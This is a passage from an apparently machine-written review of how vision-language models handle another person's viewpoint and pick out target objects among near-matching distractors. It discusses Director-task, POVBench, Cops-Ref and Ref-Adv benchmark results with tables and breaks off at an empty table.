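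Reaching for a hidden object is stronger evidence of a mistake than looking at it. A hidden candle, unlike a toy monkey, matches the word "candle", so it may draw the eye of a listener who has no intention of choosing it. Keysar and colleagues conclude that people sometimes start from their own view and then correct it using what they know about the speaker's. Other researchers have found that listeners favour shared objects from early on. *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (Barr and colleagues, 2025) reports two newer eye-tracking experiments in which listeners identified the object early only when the phrase became clear early from both views. When the views conflicted, listeners looked less at the target and responded more slowly. Human performance is therefore a useful comparison for models, although it is far from perfect.

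### Three steps at which a listener can fail

A listener can choose the wrong object for three reasons, and the choice alone is not enough to tell which one applies. In a noticing failure, the listener does not notice that the speaker's view matters. In a viewpoint failure, it notices this but misjudges which objects the speaker can see or which side is the speaker's left. In a locating failure, it understands the speaker's view but then fails to locate the object, for example by naming the wrong slot.

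If success requires all three steps, and lucky guesses are rare, then

success = n × v × l

where n is the share of trials in which the listener takes the speaker's view into account, v is the share of those in which it works that view out correctly, and l is the share of those in which it then locates the object. A control trial in which both views lead to the same answer gives an estimate of l, because the listener can skip the first two steps. Dividing success in test trials by success in control trials then gives an estimate of n × v. Separating n from v takes a further comparison, such as telling the listener outright that the view matters.

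### The Director task with four OpenAI models

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of four-by-four grids of objects for *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*. The model sees the grid from the front, and the user stands behind it. Some cells have opaque backs, so the user can't see what is in them. The user asks for an object and the model names a cell, such as C3. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. All four models date from July 2024 to April 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer ones.

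The grids test two kinds of difference between the user's view and the model's. In some grids, the user cannot see an object that also fits the description. In others, the user asks for the leftmost or rightmost object "from my point of view", which reverses left and right for the model. The control for this reversal uses the same kind of request with "from your point of view". The table gives accuracy in percent, estimated by logistic regression over picture trials and matching text trials.

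| Model | No hidden alternative → hidden alternative | Left and right from the model's side → from the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.1 → 20.2 | 52.6 → 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 → 19.7 | 56.8 → 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 92.8 → 49.7 | 94.9 → 19.1 |
| o3 | 98.2 → 59.1 | 96.7 → 97.1 |

The controls show that locating objects is not the main problem for the reasoning models. o4-mini finds the leftmost or rightmost object 94.9% of the time from its own side but only 19.1% of the time from the user's side, which puts n × v at about 0.20. Its wrong answers often lie towards the opposite end of the row, as they would if it had used its own left and right. A model that handles one difference between the two views can still do worse on another. o3 has no trouble with left and right, but its n × v for hidden objects is only about 0.60.

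This pattern is odd because hidden objects ought to be the easier case. Children learn to judge whether someone can see an object before they learn to judge how it looks from that person's position.

The text trials replace the picture with a written grid that lists the objects and their sizes and labels each closed cell "BLOCKED". A hidden alternative lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 42.0% in text and from 74.3% to 29.2% in pictures, so difficulty seeing the opaque backs cannot be the main cause. In text, the models could work out what the user can see by doing little more than reading a label. They seem to have had the information but not applied it, which looks more like a noticing failure than a viewpoint failure.

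The strength of this evidence depends on what the models were told, and the paper prints two different prompts for the task. One states that some cells are blocked from the user's view and that the user wants an item they can see, so a model that failed with this prompt erred despite an explicit warning. The other mentions only the opaque backs and the user's position behind the grid, so a model that failed with it didn't work out for itself that some cells were hidden from the user.

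The type of description also matters. A hidden alternative lowers o3's accuracy from 95.7% to 72.2% when the request has no relative adjective ("the red book"), but from 99.0% to 53.5% when it has a size word ("the largest red book"). A likely reason is that a model that ignores the opaque backs has to guess between equally good red books in the first case and sometimes guesses right, whereas with a size word the hidden book can fit the description better than the target, like the hidden candle. The regression coefficients imply that o3 succeeds about 25% of the time when a scene combines a hidden alternative with reversed left and right.

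The two reasoning models are more accurate than the others in most conditions, but whether reasoning makes them more robust depends on the measure. With a hidden alternative, accuracy drops by 39 points for o3 and 41 for GPT-4o. o3 loses a smaller share of its original success (40%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o), but it fails 23 times as often as before, while GPT-4o fails twice as often. The comparison also does not isolate reasoning, because the models differ in other ways and all four could call a tool to write out their thoughts before answering. A cleaner test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model.

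### Viewpoints between the same and the opposite

Prunty and colleagues also ran the Rotating Figure Task, which focuses on the viewpoint step. It shows a room from above, with a person and a number or letter on the floor, and the model has to say, for example, whether the person sees a 6 or a 9. The question is explicitly about the person's view, so the model does not have to notice that this view matters, and there is only one symbol to find.

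Control questions tested the abilities that the task requires. The models correctly read the symbol as it appears in the image 82% to 91% of the time. They were worse at naming the colour of the wall in front of the person, which they got right 40% to 72% of the time, even though an arrow showed where the person was looking. Excluding cases where the person looked close to a corner, which makes the answer unclear, raised accuracy only to 44% to 80%. Part of the viewpoint failure therefore comes from misreading which way someone faces.

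o3 named the symbol as the person would see it in 60% of trials when the two views differed by less than 45°, and in 72% when they were nearly opposite. In between, its accuracy was only 33% to 37%. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models use a shortcut, such as turning a 6 into a 9 or swapping left and right, which works only for opposite views. This could explain why o3 handled left and right so well in the Director task, where the user always stands directly opposite. People's accuracy on this kind of task is high at every angle, although they take longer as the angle grows.

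The shortcut would do little for a household robot, since people rarely stand exactly opposite it. Because of the shortcut, a test with only opposite views can also overstate a model's ability. Tang and colleagues found the most errors at wide angles, but their speakers often didn't make clear whose left they meant. The Rotating Figure Task, by contrast, always specifies whose view to use.

### POVBench and a speaker who is no longer there

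In both of Prunty and colleagues' tasks, the model sees the whole scene in one picture. Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026) do not give the model this help in *Contextual Observer Grounding*. Their benchmark, POVBench, gives the model up to 30 pictures from a robot's tour of a simulated house and a sentence in which someone recalls where they saw an object. The object is usually not in any of the pictures. The model has to choose a picture and mark the point where the object should be.

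The benchmark has 813 test cases in each of three conditions, which differ in how the model learns where the speaker stood:

- Inferred: "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." The model has to work out that the speaker was at a lamp.
- Stated: the sentence says that the bulb was in the floor lamp.
- Given: the sentence is only "The book was to the left of the bed", and a single picture from the speaker's position replaces the tour.

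The score is the distance between the model's point and the true one, with the picture's width and height each scaled to 1, so lower is better. Always choosing the middle of the picture would give an average error of about 0.38 if the true points were evenly distributed. The table shows six of the models, ordered by their error in the Given condition.

| Model | Inferred | Stated | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
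| GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.232 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.372 | 0.369 | 0.296 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.489 | 0.487 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.488 |

Naming the lamp hardly lowers the error. The largest drop is 0.012, and the average over the nine model set-ups that ran in every condition falls from 0.405 to 0.401. Supplying the speaker's view lowers the average to 0.338 and GPT-5.4's error by 39%.

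The small gain from naming the lamp could mean that models already infer the speaker's position well, or that they cannot use the position even when it is given. The large errors in both conditions fit the second explanation better, and an extra experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B also supports it. When Shirasaka and colleagues marked the speaker's position in the pictures, the error rose from 0.372 to 0.398. It fell to 0.342 when they also marked the sentence's landmark, such as the bed.

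The step from Stated to Given is meant to remove only the viewpoint problem, but the model also no longer has to choose among 30 pictures, and the camera in the new picture points straight at the landmark. This puts the landmark in the middle and the target probably close by, so a model that understood nothing about left and right could still improve by choosing a point near the middle. The gain from seeing the speaker's view therefore probably overestimates how much the viewpoint problem hurts performance.

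Some of the remaining error comes from the format of the answers rather than from spatial reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B often gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1,000 when the prompt asked for 0 to 511, which put 21% of its answers in the Inferred condition outside the picture. These count as locating failures, although the model may have identified the right place and reported it on the wrong scale.

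Step-by-step instructions helped Qwen3-VL-8B more than the marks did. A prompt telling it to define the directions, find the landmark, list the surroundings and then estimate the target lowered its error in the Inferred condition from 0.372 to 0.294. However, the model gave a usable answer in only 85% of cases, and the error was calculated only on those. If the missing cases were harder than average, the true gain is smaller.

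Shirasaka and colleagues repeated the test with video tours of two real houses and graded the answers by hand. Gemma-4 did best, at 41% in the Inferred condition, 38% in Stated and 47% in Given, although it had been among the weaker models in the simulated houses. GPT-5.4 scored 29%, 21% and 41%. There were only 102 cases across the three conditions, so each rate is based on about 34 answers, and GPT-5.4's drop from 29% to 21% is a difference of three answers.

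### Choosing between "mine", "yours", "this one" and "that one"

The speaker needs to keep track of viewpoints too. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests words whose correct use depends on who is speaking and where. Its pictures show a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects. The participant plays the boy or the girl and chooses one of four messages, such as "I prefer this one" or "You prefer that one", so a random choice is right a quarter of the time.

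The study had three tasks, each with 120 people, and seven models did 6,144 trials per task. When the messages named different objects, such as a boat and a camera, most models came close to human accuracy. When the messages used "mine" and "yours", people were right 93% of the time and the best model, Llama-4-Scout, was right 85.7% of the time. With "this one" and "that one", people scored 83% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 70.2%.

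Some of the answers that count against people in their 83% score may not be mistakes. In a separate rating task, people's acceptance of "this" and "that" changed gradually with distance, so the answer that counts as correct is partly a matter of convention. People also saw a speech bubble and the direction of each character's gaze, while the models saw a green square around the target and received text stating who was speaking and who was looking.

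The green square removes most of the locating step, and the four messages help separate the other two steps. A wrong "I" or "you" means the model lost track of whose preference the message expresses, and a wrong "this" or "that" means it misjudged the object's distance from the speaker. Dong, Luo and colleagues told the three best models to consider who is speaking, whose preference it is and how far away the object is. These instructions brought performance on "mine" and "yours" close to the human level. With "this" and "that", they mainly reduced errors in "I" and "you", while the distance errors persisted. A reminder can therefore fix much of the noticing failure, but it does not enable a model to work out distances from another person's position.

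Another test removed the sentence that told the model which character it was playing. The three best models became less accurate, but the other four changed little or improved slightly, so they had apparently not used that information much.

### Drawing the other viewpoint into the picture

One remedy for models that struggle to reason from another viewpoint is to have them draw it. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 to do this. The model first decides whether the question requires a viewpoint other than the camera's. If so, it identifies the person or object whose viewpoint matters and predicts four points in the image: the origin and the tips of three arrows showing front, left and up from that viewpoint. A simple program draws the arrows on the image, and the model answers with the help of the new picture.

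The model first learned to predict the arrows from images of people and objects with known orientations, along with examples where it should draw nothing. It was then trained on spatial questions, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

Xiao and colleagues tested the result on parts of three sets of spatial questions, OmniSpatial, 3DSRBench and ViewSpatial-Bench. The table gives accuracy in percent for the larger version.

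| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | LeRF-9B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSpatial, camera's viewpoint | 80.2 | 74.3 | −5.9 |
| OmniSpatial, viewpoint of someone or something in the scene | 47.1 | 54.0 | +6.9 |
| OmniSpatial, imagined viewpoint | 44.6 | 55.7 | +11.1 |
| 3DSRBench, orientation | 48.2 | 53.8 | +5.6 |
| 3DSRBench, several objects | 48.7 | 50.3 | +1.6 |
| ViewSpatial-Bench, direction a person faces | 56.2 | 61.9 | +5.7 |
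| ViewSpatial-Bench, location relative to a person | 65.5 | 74.2 | +8.7 |

The largest gain, 11.1 points, amounts to about nine questions, because the published percentages imply that OmniSpatial has only 83 questions about imagined viewpoints.

LeRF's failures are easier to separate than an ordinary model's because it exposes its intermediate steps. It draws arrows when it detects that a question needs another viewpoint. LeRF-9B does this for over 84% of the OmniSpatial questions that need one and for only 2.9% of those that don't. The arrows also show how well it works out the viewpoint. On a separate set of images of people, all three arrows were within 30° of the correct direction in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. LeRF-9B still answers only 54% of the questions about viewpoints in the scene correctly, so many of its errors probably arise after it has drawn reasonable arrows.

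The training accounts for more of the gain than the drawing does. Overall accuracy on the OmniSpatial questions rose from 52.8% to 58.0% with the full method, and to 57.2% when Xiao and colleagues used the same two stages of training but never showed the model its arrows. The arrows mattered mainly for imagined viewpoints, where accuracy was 55.7% with them and 49.4% without. Turning the arrows by 90° lowered overall accuracy by only 3.9 points, so the model evidently uses the arrows but does not depend on them.

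The training also lowered LeRF-9B's score by 5.9 points on questions about the camera's own viewpoint. The model drew unnecessary arrows for only 2.9% of those questions, so the arrows can explain at most half of the drop. The rest must come from changes that training made to the model itself.

These benchmarks test directions and relative positions, and the arrows show only which way is front, left and up. The arrows could help a model find "the mug to the left of the laptop", but they do not show what blocks a person's line of sight. To avoid picking the hidden candle, a model would need to know which slots are closed from the director's side.

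## Cops-Ref and other early tests with added distractors

Many photographs contain no object that competes with the target as closely as the hidden candle did in the Director task, so a model can find the target using only part of the expression, or none of it. After measuring how often this happens, researchers built harder tests, either by rewriting the expression to describe a different object in the same image or by adding objects that resembled the target.

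### Expressions shuffled, shortened and removed

Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, studied two systems designed to use the relations between objects. Both systems chose among the ground-truth bounding boxes of the objects in RefCOCOg photographs. Cirik and colleagues altered the expressions in the training and test data and retrained the systems from scratch. The table gives the percentage of targets found.

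| Expression available to the system | CMN | LSTM+CNN-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| All words, in random order | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Nouns only | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Adjectives only | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| None | 41.1 | not tested |

Without the expression, CMN's accuracy was twice the 20.4% expected from random choice. Adding the complete expression raised accuracy by another 29.4 points. Shuffling the words reduced that gain by 3.0 points, and deleting every verb and preposition, including words such as "behind", reduced it by only 1.8.

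The high score without an expression probably comes from the choice of targets. Every RefCOCOg target shares its image with others of its type, so a system can learn to ignore an object that is the only one of its type, such as a single backpack. Of 90 object categories, 43 were targets less than 1% of the times they appeared. Similar regularities may help newer models find the target when the expression is only "the one".

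Cirik and colleagues also built two simple networks. One discarded unlikely objects without using the expression, and the other used the expression only to predict the target's category. Together they ranked the target first in 48.8% of cases and among their top two in 84.2%. In most of these photographs, knowing the category leaves about two candidates, and the rest of the expression is needed only to choose between them.

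Because the systems were trained on the altered expressions, these results mainly show how little of an expression a system needs for RefCOCOg. A system trained on normal sentences might still use word order, even if it could have learned to do the task without it.

### Ref-Adv (2020): the same image with a new target

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, showed each shuffled expression and its image to five workers and counted an item as solved if at least three chose the target. The workers solved 83.7% of the RefCOCOg test set. This means that a listener can identify the target in those items without being given the word order, but the order may still matter, since people can often reconstruct it from shuffled words.

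The solved items became Ref-Easy and the other 1,568 became Ref-Hard. For each Ref-Hard item, Akula and colleagues picked the object that people had most often confused with the target. Workers then wrote an expression for that object, keeping most of the original content words. For example, "The glass of water next to the saucer with the cup on it" became "The cup on the saucer, next to the glass of water". Three other workers tried each new expression, and it stayed in the set if at least two found the intended object. The resulting dataset, Ref-Adv (2020), has 3,704 expressions.

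Four systems trained on RefCOCOg chose among marked boxes. MattNet scores the target's appearance, location and relations separately, and ViLBERT was pretrained on a large collection of images and text. Human performance was measured on 100 items from each set.

| Listener | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.11 | 54.47 | 42.90 |
| CMN | 69.55 | 68.63 | 49.50 |
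| MattNet | 80.96 | 65.94 | 54.64 |
| ViLBERT | 85.93 | 72.00 | 70.90 |
| People | 98 | 95 | 96 |

From Ref-Easy to Ref-Adv (2020), the drop ranges from 15.0 points for ViLBERT to 26.3 for MattNet, compared with 2 for people. Akula and colleagues conclude that the systems make poor use of linguistic structure, a conclusion that fits CMN better than ViLBERT. Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv (2020) share their images and most of their words, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the rewriting. CMN loses 19.1 points from Ref-Hard to Ref-Adv (2020), but ViLBERT loses only 1.1, which is within sampling error. Nearly all of ViLBERT's drop occurs between Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard, which differ in their items and in the length of their expressions.

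A simple bound shows that ViLBERT must often respond to the rewriting. The original and rewritten expressions have different targets, so a system that chose the same box for both could be right at most once. If a and b are the success rates on the two sets, and the pairs are evenly represented, the share of pairs with two correct answers is at least

a + b − 1

The bound is 43% for ViLBERT (0.72 + 0.71 − 1) and 18% for CMN. It is uninformative for GroundNet, whose two values sum to less than 1.

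Some of the rewritten expressions require little grammar to understand. In four of the eight examples that Akula and colleagues print, the new target belongs to a different category from the old one and is named first in the new expression. A model that matched only the first noun would do well on those.

Rewriting the expression leaves the image and the candidate objects unchanged, so clutter cannot explain the additional errors. For the same reason, this method cannot measure how more distractors affect a model. The new target may also be unusual, such as a crowd instead of a bus, which would lower the accuracy of a model that has learned which objects people normally describe.

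### VIRO's 2026 result on Ref-Adv (2020)

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, tested a system not trained on the RefCOCO datasets. A language model translates the expression into a short program of fixed operations, such as finding an object or comparing positions. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text, proposes the boxes. Many operations check their own results, so the program can stop and report that no object matches the expression.

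VIRO scored 64.2% on Ref-Adv (2020), or 63.8% when failed programs count as errors. Grounding DINO alone scored 60.5%. Two older systems that also write programs, ViperGPT and HYDRA, scored 64.8% and 65.8% when their programs ran, but only 57.3% and 41.7% with failures included. VIRO's advantage over them therefore comes from its programs failing less often.

VIRO's 64.2% is not comparable with ViLBERT's 70.9% from 2020, because ViLBERT had trained on RefCOCOg and chose among marked boxes, while VIRO had to locate the object itself. VIRO's score is also weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. Park and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 89.0% on RefCOCOg, compared with 66.3% for VIRO, but they give no Ref-Adv (2020) score for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

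The change in accuracy from RefCOCOg to Ref-Adv (2020) is more informative than the accuracy itself. With failures counted as errors, VIRO drops by 2.5 points, while the detectors Grounding DINO and GLIP-L rise by 1.0 and 3.1. The systems trained on RefCOCOg in 2020 dropped by 13 to 24 points from the full test set. This suggests that much of the earlier drop came from patterns learned on RefCOCOg, although the systems differ in many other ways.

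### Synthetic scenes in CLEVR-Ref+

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids instead of photographs, which limit what a tester can control. The program that creates each scene records the position, colour, size, material and shape of every object, so it can identify the correct answer without human labels. It can also identify the objects that should remain after each step of an expression such as "The large block(s) that have the same color as the metal sphere".

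The generator also controls how many near-matches remain. The original procedure decided by coin flip whether to include each of the four attributes, so descriptions usually included several and fitted very few objects. Liu and colleagues found that this made the target too easy to identify from its own attributes. Their version counts how many objects would fit each combination of attributes, picks one of those counts at random, and then picks a combination with that count.

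This control made it possible to locate specific weaknesses. RMI, which outlines the target, had an average IoU of 0.91 on simple descriptions that did not give a position in a sequence, but 0.27 on those that did, such as "the second sphere from left". MattNet chose the correct box for 63.4% of expressions with two spatial relations, but for only 45.4% of those that required matching an attribute of another object. All the systems also did worse as the number of objects rose, which could be due to the additional candidates, the greater overlap in the image, or both.

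The trade-off is that CLEVR-Ref+ is less realistic. Cops-Ref, described next, reports that it has three object categories, 12 attributes and five relations. A system could master them all and still be unable to tell a sleeping cat from a sitting one. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their findings transfer to real images.

### Thirteen photographs for one expression

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cops-Ref*, tried to keep some of this control while using real photographs. Their images come from GQA, a collection with scene graphs, which list the objects in each image with their attributes and relations. To generate an expression, a program takes these steps:

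1. It picks one of six logical forms: a chain of relations, "and", "or", an order ("the first glass from the left"), a shared attribute, or "not".
2. It starts from the target in the scene graph and collects the attributes and related objects that the form requires.
3. It inserts them into a sentence template.

For one target, the program collects a cat that is on the left and sleeping, the relation "resting", and a white towel. The expression is "The cat on the left that is sleeping and resting on the white towel".

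Chen and colleagues then search for other photographs that could mislead a listener. Each test expression comes with three photographs of each of four types:

- **Different category:** the photograph has no cat.
- **Same category:** it has a cat.
- **Same category and attributes:** it has a cat with the same attributes, such as sleeping.
- **Same objects, different relation:** it has a cat and a towel, but the cat is not resting on the towel.

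In Cops-Ref, a model has to find the one correct object among those in 13 photographs. Together, the photographs contain 262.5 candidates on average, including 20.3 in the target's category. Scene graphs often omit details, so an object chosen as a distractor may also fit the expression. Chen and colleagues checked the test set by hand and removed such cases.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of systems that were trained without distractor images and chose among the ground-truth boxes. GroundeR is a simple baseline, and "no expression" is a version of it that receives no referring expression.

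| Added photographs | Random choice | GroundeR, no expression | GroundeR | MattNet | CM-Att-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 27.1 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Different category | 1.7 | 7.7 | 60.2 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| Same category | 1.8 | 7.9 | 38.5 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| Same category and attributes | 1.9 | 8.0 | 35.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Same objects, different relation | 1.7 | 8.0 | 38.9 | 45.8 | 48.4 |
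| All 12 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 28.0 |

Adding three photographs without a cat lowers MattNet's accuracy by 8.8 points, and adding three with a cat lowers it by 32.7. Both conditions have about the same number of candidates, so most of the larger drop comes from the shared category. When the added cats are also asleep, accuracy falls by only another 2.7 points. If MattNet had used the attributes well, it would have rejected most of the cats that were awake, and most of the drop would have come from the photographs of sleeping cats.

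MattNet did use information in the expression beyond the object's category. It succeeded 26.3% of the time, whereas picking at random among 20 candidates in the right category would succeed about 5% of the time.

The four types of photograph also tend to make MattNet fail on the same items. With any one type added, it keeps 55% to 89% of its original success rate. If the types acted independently, multiplying the four fractions would predict a success rate of about 13% with all 12 photographs. The actual rate is twice that, so some targets apparently stand out against every type, while others are easy to confuse with almost anything.

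Cops-Ref largely fixes the weakness that Cirik and colleagues found, since a system that isn't given the expression scores only 2.2%. Word order also matters more. With all the added photographs present, GroundeR loses 31% of its score when the words are shuffled, compared with 4% for CMN on RefCOCOg. Most of that increase comes from the expressions, however, because GroundeR already loses 23% without the added photographs.

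### FineCops-Ref and graded difficulty

*FineCops-Ref* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) returned to single photographs. Its expressions were also generated from GQA's scene graphs, but GPT-3.5 rewrote them in more natural language, and people removed faulty items from the test set. Its difficulty levels depend on the scene instead of the length of the sentence. At level 1, no other object shares the target's category. At level 2, at least one does, and a single attribute or relation distinguishes the target. At level 3, it takes two or more attributes or relations to distinguish the target.

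The table gives Acc@0.5. MM-GDINO-L is a large version of Grounding DINO, and CogVLM and CogCom are vision-language models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-GDINO-L | 85.13 | 43.54 | 42.89 |
| CogVLM | 74.59 | 62.49 | 57.11 |
| CogCom | 76.23 | 60.86 | 60.08 |
| GPT-4V, choosing numbered regions | 55.94 | 45.94 | 49.29 |
| CogVLM, trained on FineCops-Ref | 89.23 | 72.74 | 72.61 |

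Every model in the table shows its largest drop when the first distractor of the same category appears. MM-GDINO-L's score halves, as it would if the model found the right category as often as before and then chose at random between the two objects. Training raises CogVLM's scores at every level but leaves a 16.5-point gap between levels 1 and 2.

FineCops-Ref also contains negative examples, in which no object fits the expression. To create them, a language model changes a word in the expression or swaps two parts of it, or an image editor replaces something in the photograph. The test pairs each negative example with its original and counts a success if the model's most confident box across the two is the correct one. A model that was equally confident in both would succeed on about half the items it normally gets right. For CogVLM that would be roughly 32%, but it scored 46.7% with altered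 expressions. It scored higher when the target was replaced (53.3%) than when a landmark was replaced (44.0%). The test only requires a model to be more confident in the correct box, which is easier than refusing outright to choose an object.

A follow-up, *New Dataset and Methods for Fine-Grained Compositional Referring Expression Comprehension* (2025), found that most models still scored below 50% at level 3. UNINEXT, SimVG and InternVL2.5, which lead on the RefCOCO datasets, did relatively poorly, while Qwen2-VL was the best of the general models. High RefCOCO scores are therefore a poor guide to performance with near-matching distractors, at least for models up to early 2025.

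### Templates and sets of photographs compared with ordinary reference

People rarely refer to an object in one of 13 unrelated photographs, so the task is more like searching a photo collection than asking someone for a mug. A cat in another photograph cannot block the view of the target or lie on the same towel. A human speaker who saw the competitors would also adapt the description to them, but the program generates its sentence from the target's photograph alone.

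The set-up may also penalise systems that never learned to compare regions across photographs. MattNet's training compares regions only within one photograph, so nothing makes its scores comparable across photographs. Chen and colleagues tried adding regions from other photographs to the training as wrong answers. With all 12 distracting photographs present, adding random regions raised accuracy only from 26.3% to 27.6%. Adding regions of the target's category raised it to 32.2%, and adding regions chosen for similar descriptions raised it to 33.8%. Unfamiliarity with several photographs therefore seems to explain little of the drop, and lack of practice with near-matches seems to explain more.

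The wording of the templates does not seem to make the tests artificially hard either. In FineCops-Ref, CogVLM scored 71.2% on the template sentences and 64.7% on the rewritten ones, perhaps because the templates always name the target first. The rewriting may have introduced some errors, but if stilted sentences were confusing the models, one would expect the opposite result. Models can also learn something about human language from templates. A MattNet trained only on Cops-Ref scored 56.5% and 64.5% on the two test parts of RefCOCO, about two-thirds and three-quarters of what a version trained on RefCOCO achieved.

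Cops-Ref's set-up is artificial, but it allows the distractors to change while the target, its photograph and the expression stay the same. Its results are therefore good evidence of which kinds of distractor reduce accuracy most, but they are not a reliable guide to how often a household robot would pick up the wrong mug. FineCops-Ref supports the main finding in ordinary single photographs, but its difficulty levels use different photographs, whose targets may also differ in size or visibility. Neither dataset includes photographs of the same scene with and without a distractor.

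## Ref-Adv: photographs with objects that almost fit the description

Ref-Adv (2026), Dong and colleagues' dataset, builds each expression around objects that almost match the target and already appear with it in one ordinary photograph. Cops-Ref instead controlled its distractors by spreading them over separate photographs. Ref-Adv has 5,000 targets in 2,833 photographs. Models that find about 90% of targets in the RefCOCO datasets mostly find 50% to 64% in Ref-Adv. The dataset is unrelated to Ref-Adv (2020), which reworded RefCOCOg expressions.

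### An expression built from two differences

The photographs come from the validation and test sets of COCO and OpenImages, another large collection with labelled objects. Dong and colleagues kept only photographs with at least three objects of one category, so every target has at least two distractors. They also wanted each photograph to contain a hard distractor, an object that fits only part of the expression.

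At first, GPT-4o wrote each complete expression in one step. It tended to add too many details, so a listener could find the target from a few of them and ignore the rest. Ref-Adv therefore splits the work into two queries, after a program labels each candidate with a number. In the first query, GPT-4o puts the two most similar objects in group A and the others in group B. It then lists two differences between the groups and four between the two objects in group A, two of them noticeable and two not. In the second query, it writes four expressions for the target, each combining one difference between the groups with one difference within group A.

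A photograph might show two mugs on a tray, one full and one empty, and three more on a shelf, only one of them full. GPT-4o would probably pair the mugs on the tray. "On the tray" separates them from the other mugs, and "full" separates them from each other. If the target is the full mug on the tray, GPT-4o can write "the mug on the tray that is full" or negate the other mug's description and write "the mug on the tray that is not empty". A listener that uses only "on the tray" or only "full" is left with two mugs.

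The description needs "on the tray" only because there is also a full mug on the shelf. If every mug on the shelf were empty, "the full mug" would be enough. The prompt requires one difference of each kind but no check that both are necessary, so the procedure makes redundant details less likely without ruling them out.

Three annotators then tried to find each target in the photograph without the numbers. After seeing the correct box and reconsidering, they recorded whether the expression was correct and unambiguous and whether the photograph contained a hard distractor. Dong and colleagues kept an item only if all three approved, and 18.7% of GPT-4o's expressions passed. Each attempt cost about 0.7 cents, so each expression that passed cost less than 4 cents. GPT-4o wrote about 4,000 of the expressions in the dataset, and people wrote the rest.

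This procedure makes items difficult by choosing photographs with similar objects. Unlike the training of the placement policy in the ball game, it doesn't reward items that make a model fail. But the annotators gave their final verdict after seeing the answer, and an expression that looks clear in hindsight can still mislead someone who hears it for the first time.

### "The one", shuffled words and a missing detail

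Dong and colleagues used two models to check whether solving Ref-Adv requires using more of the expression than solving the older datasets does. The table gives Acc@0.5 in percent.

| Model and expression | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, original | 92.7 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, "the one" | 35.1 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, words shuffled | 82.8 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
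| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one descriptor deleted | 88.0 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| InternVL-3-14B, original | 92.0 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 52.3 |
| InternVL-3-14B, "the one" | 35.9 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 22.8 |
| InternVL-3-14B, words shuffled | 84.7 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 38.6 |
| InternVL-3-14B, one descriptor deleted | 87.1 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 45.2 |

When "the one" replaces the expression, both models find far fewer targets in Ref-Adv than in the older datasets. Ref-Adv's targets are therefore harder to guess from the photograph alone, so the raw scores understate the drop. We can correct for guessing as in the ball game, using each dataset's score for "the one" instead of one third. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then scores 84% on RefCOCOg and 47% on Ref-Adv, a drop of 37 points compared with 32 in the raw scores.

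The evidence from shuffled words is more mixed. InternVL-3-14B loses about the same number of points on Ref-Adv (13.7) as on RefCOCOg (13.6), but these losses are 26% and 15% of its original scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B loses 29% of its score on Ref-Adv and 16% on RefCOCOg. Some of this difference may come from sentence length rather than from how much the word order matters, because a sentence of 11 or 12 shuffled words is harder to reassemble than one of eight.

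The deletion test is the least convincing of the three. Qwen2.5-72B, a text model, listed the descriptors in each expression, deleted one at random and rewrote the sentence. The two vision-language models then lost 6.4 and 7.1 points on Ref-Adv, compared with 4.6 to 5.3 on the older datasets. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts. If every descriptor were necessary, though, a model that relied on the deleted one would have to guess between at least two objects, and its success rate would fall by half or more, but the two models kept 89% and 86% of their original scores.

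Many descriptors may therefore be redundant even in Ref-Adv, or the models may not have been using them. A model that finds the tray and then guesses between its two mugs is right half the time, with or without the word "full". Testing people on the shortened expressions would help to distinguish these explanations, because people would start to fail if the missing words were necessary.

### Thirteen models on the full dataset

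Dong and colleagues tested 13 models, 12 of them both with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The table shows selected results in percent and marks the two models that chose from numbered regions produced by a segmentation program instead of drawing boxes.

| Model | Direct answer, Acc@0.5 | Step by step, Acc@0.5 | Step by step, Acc@0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
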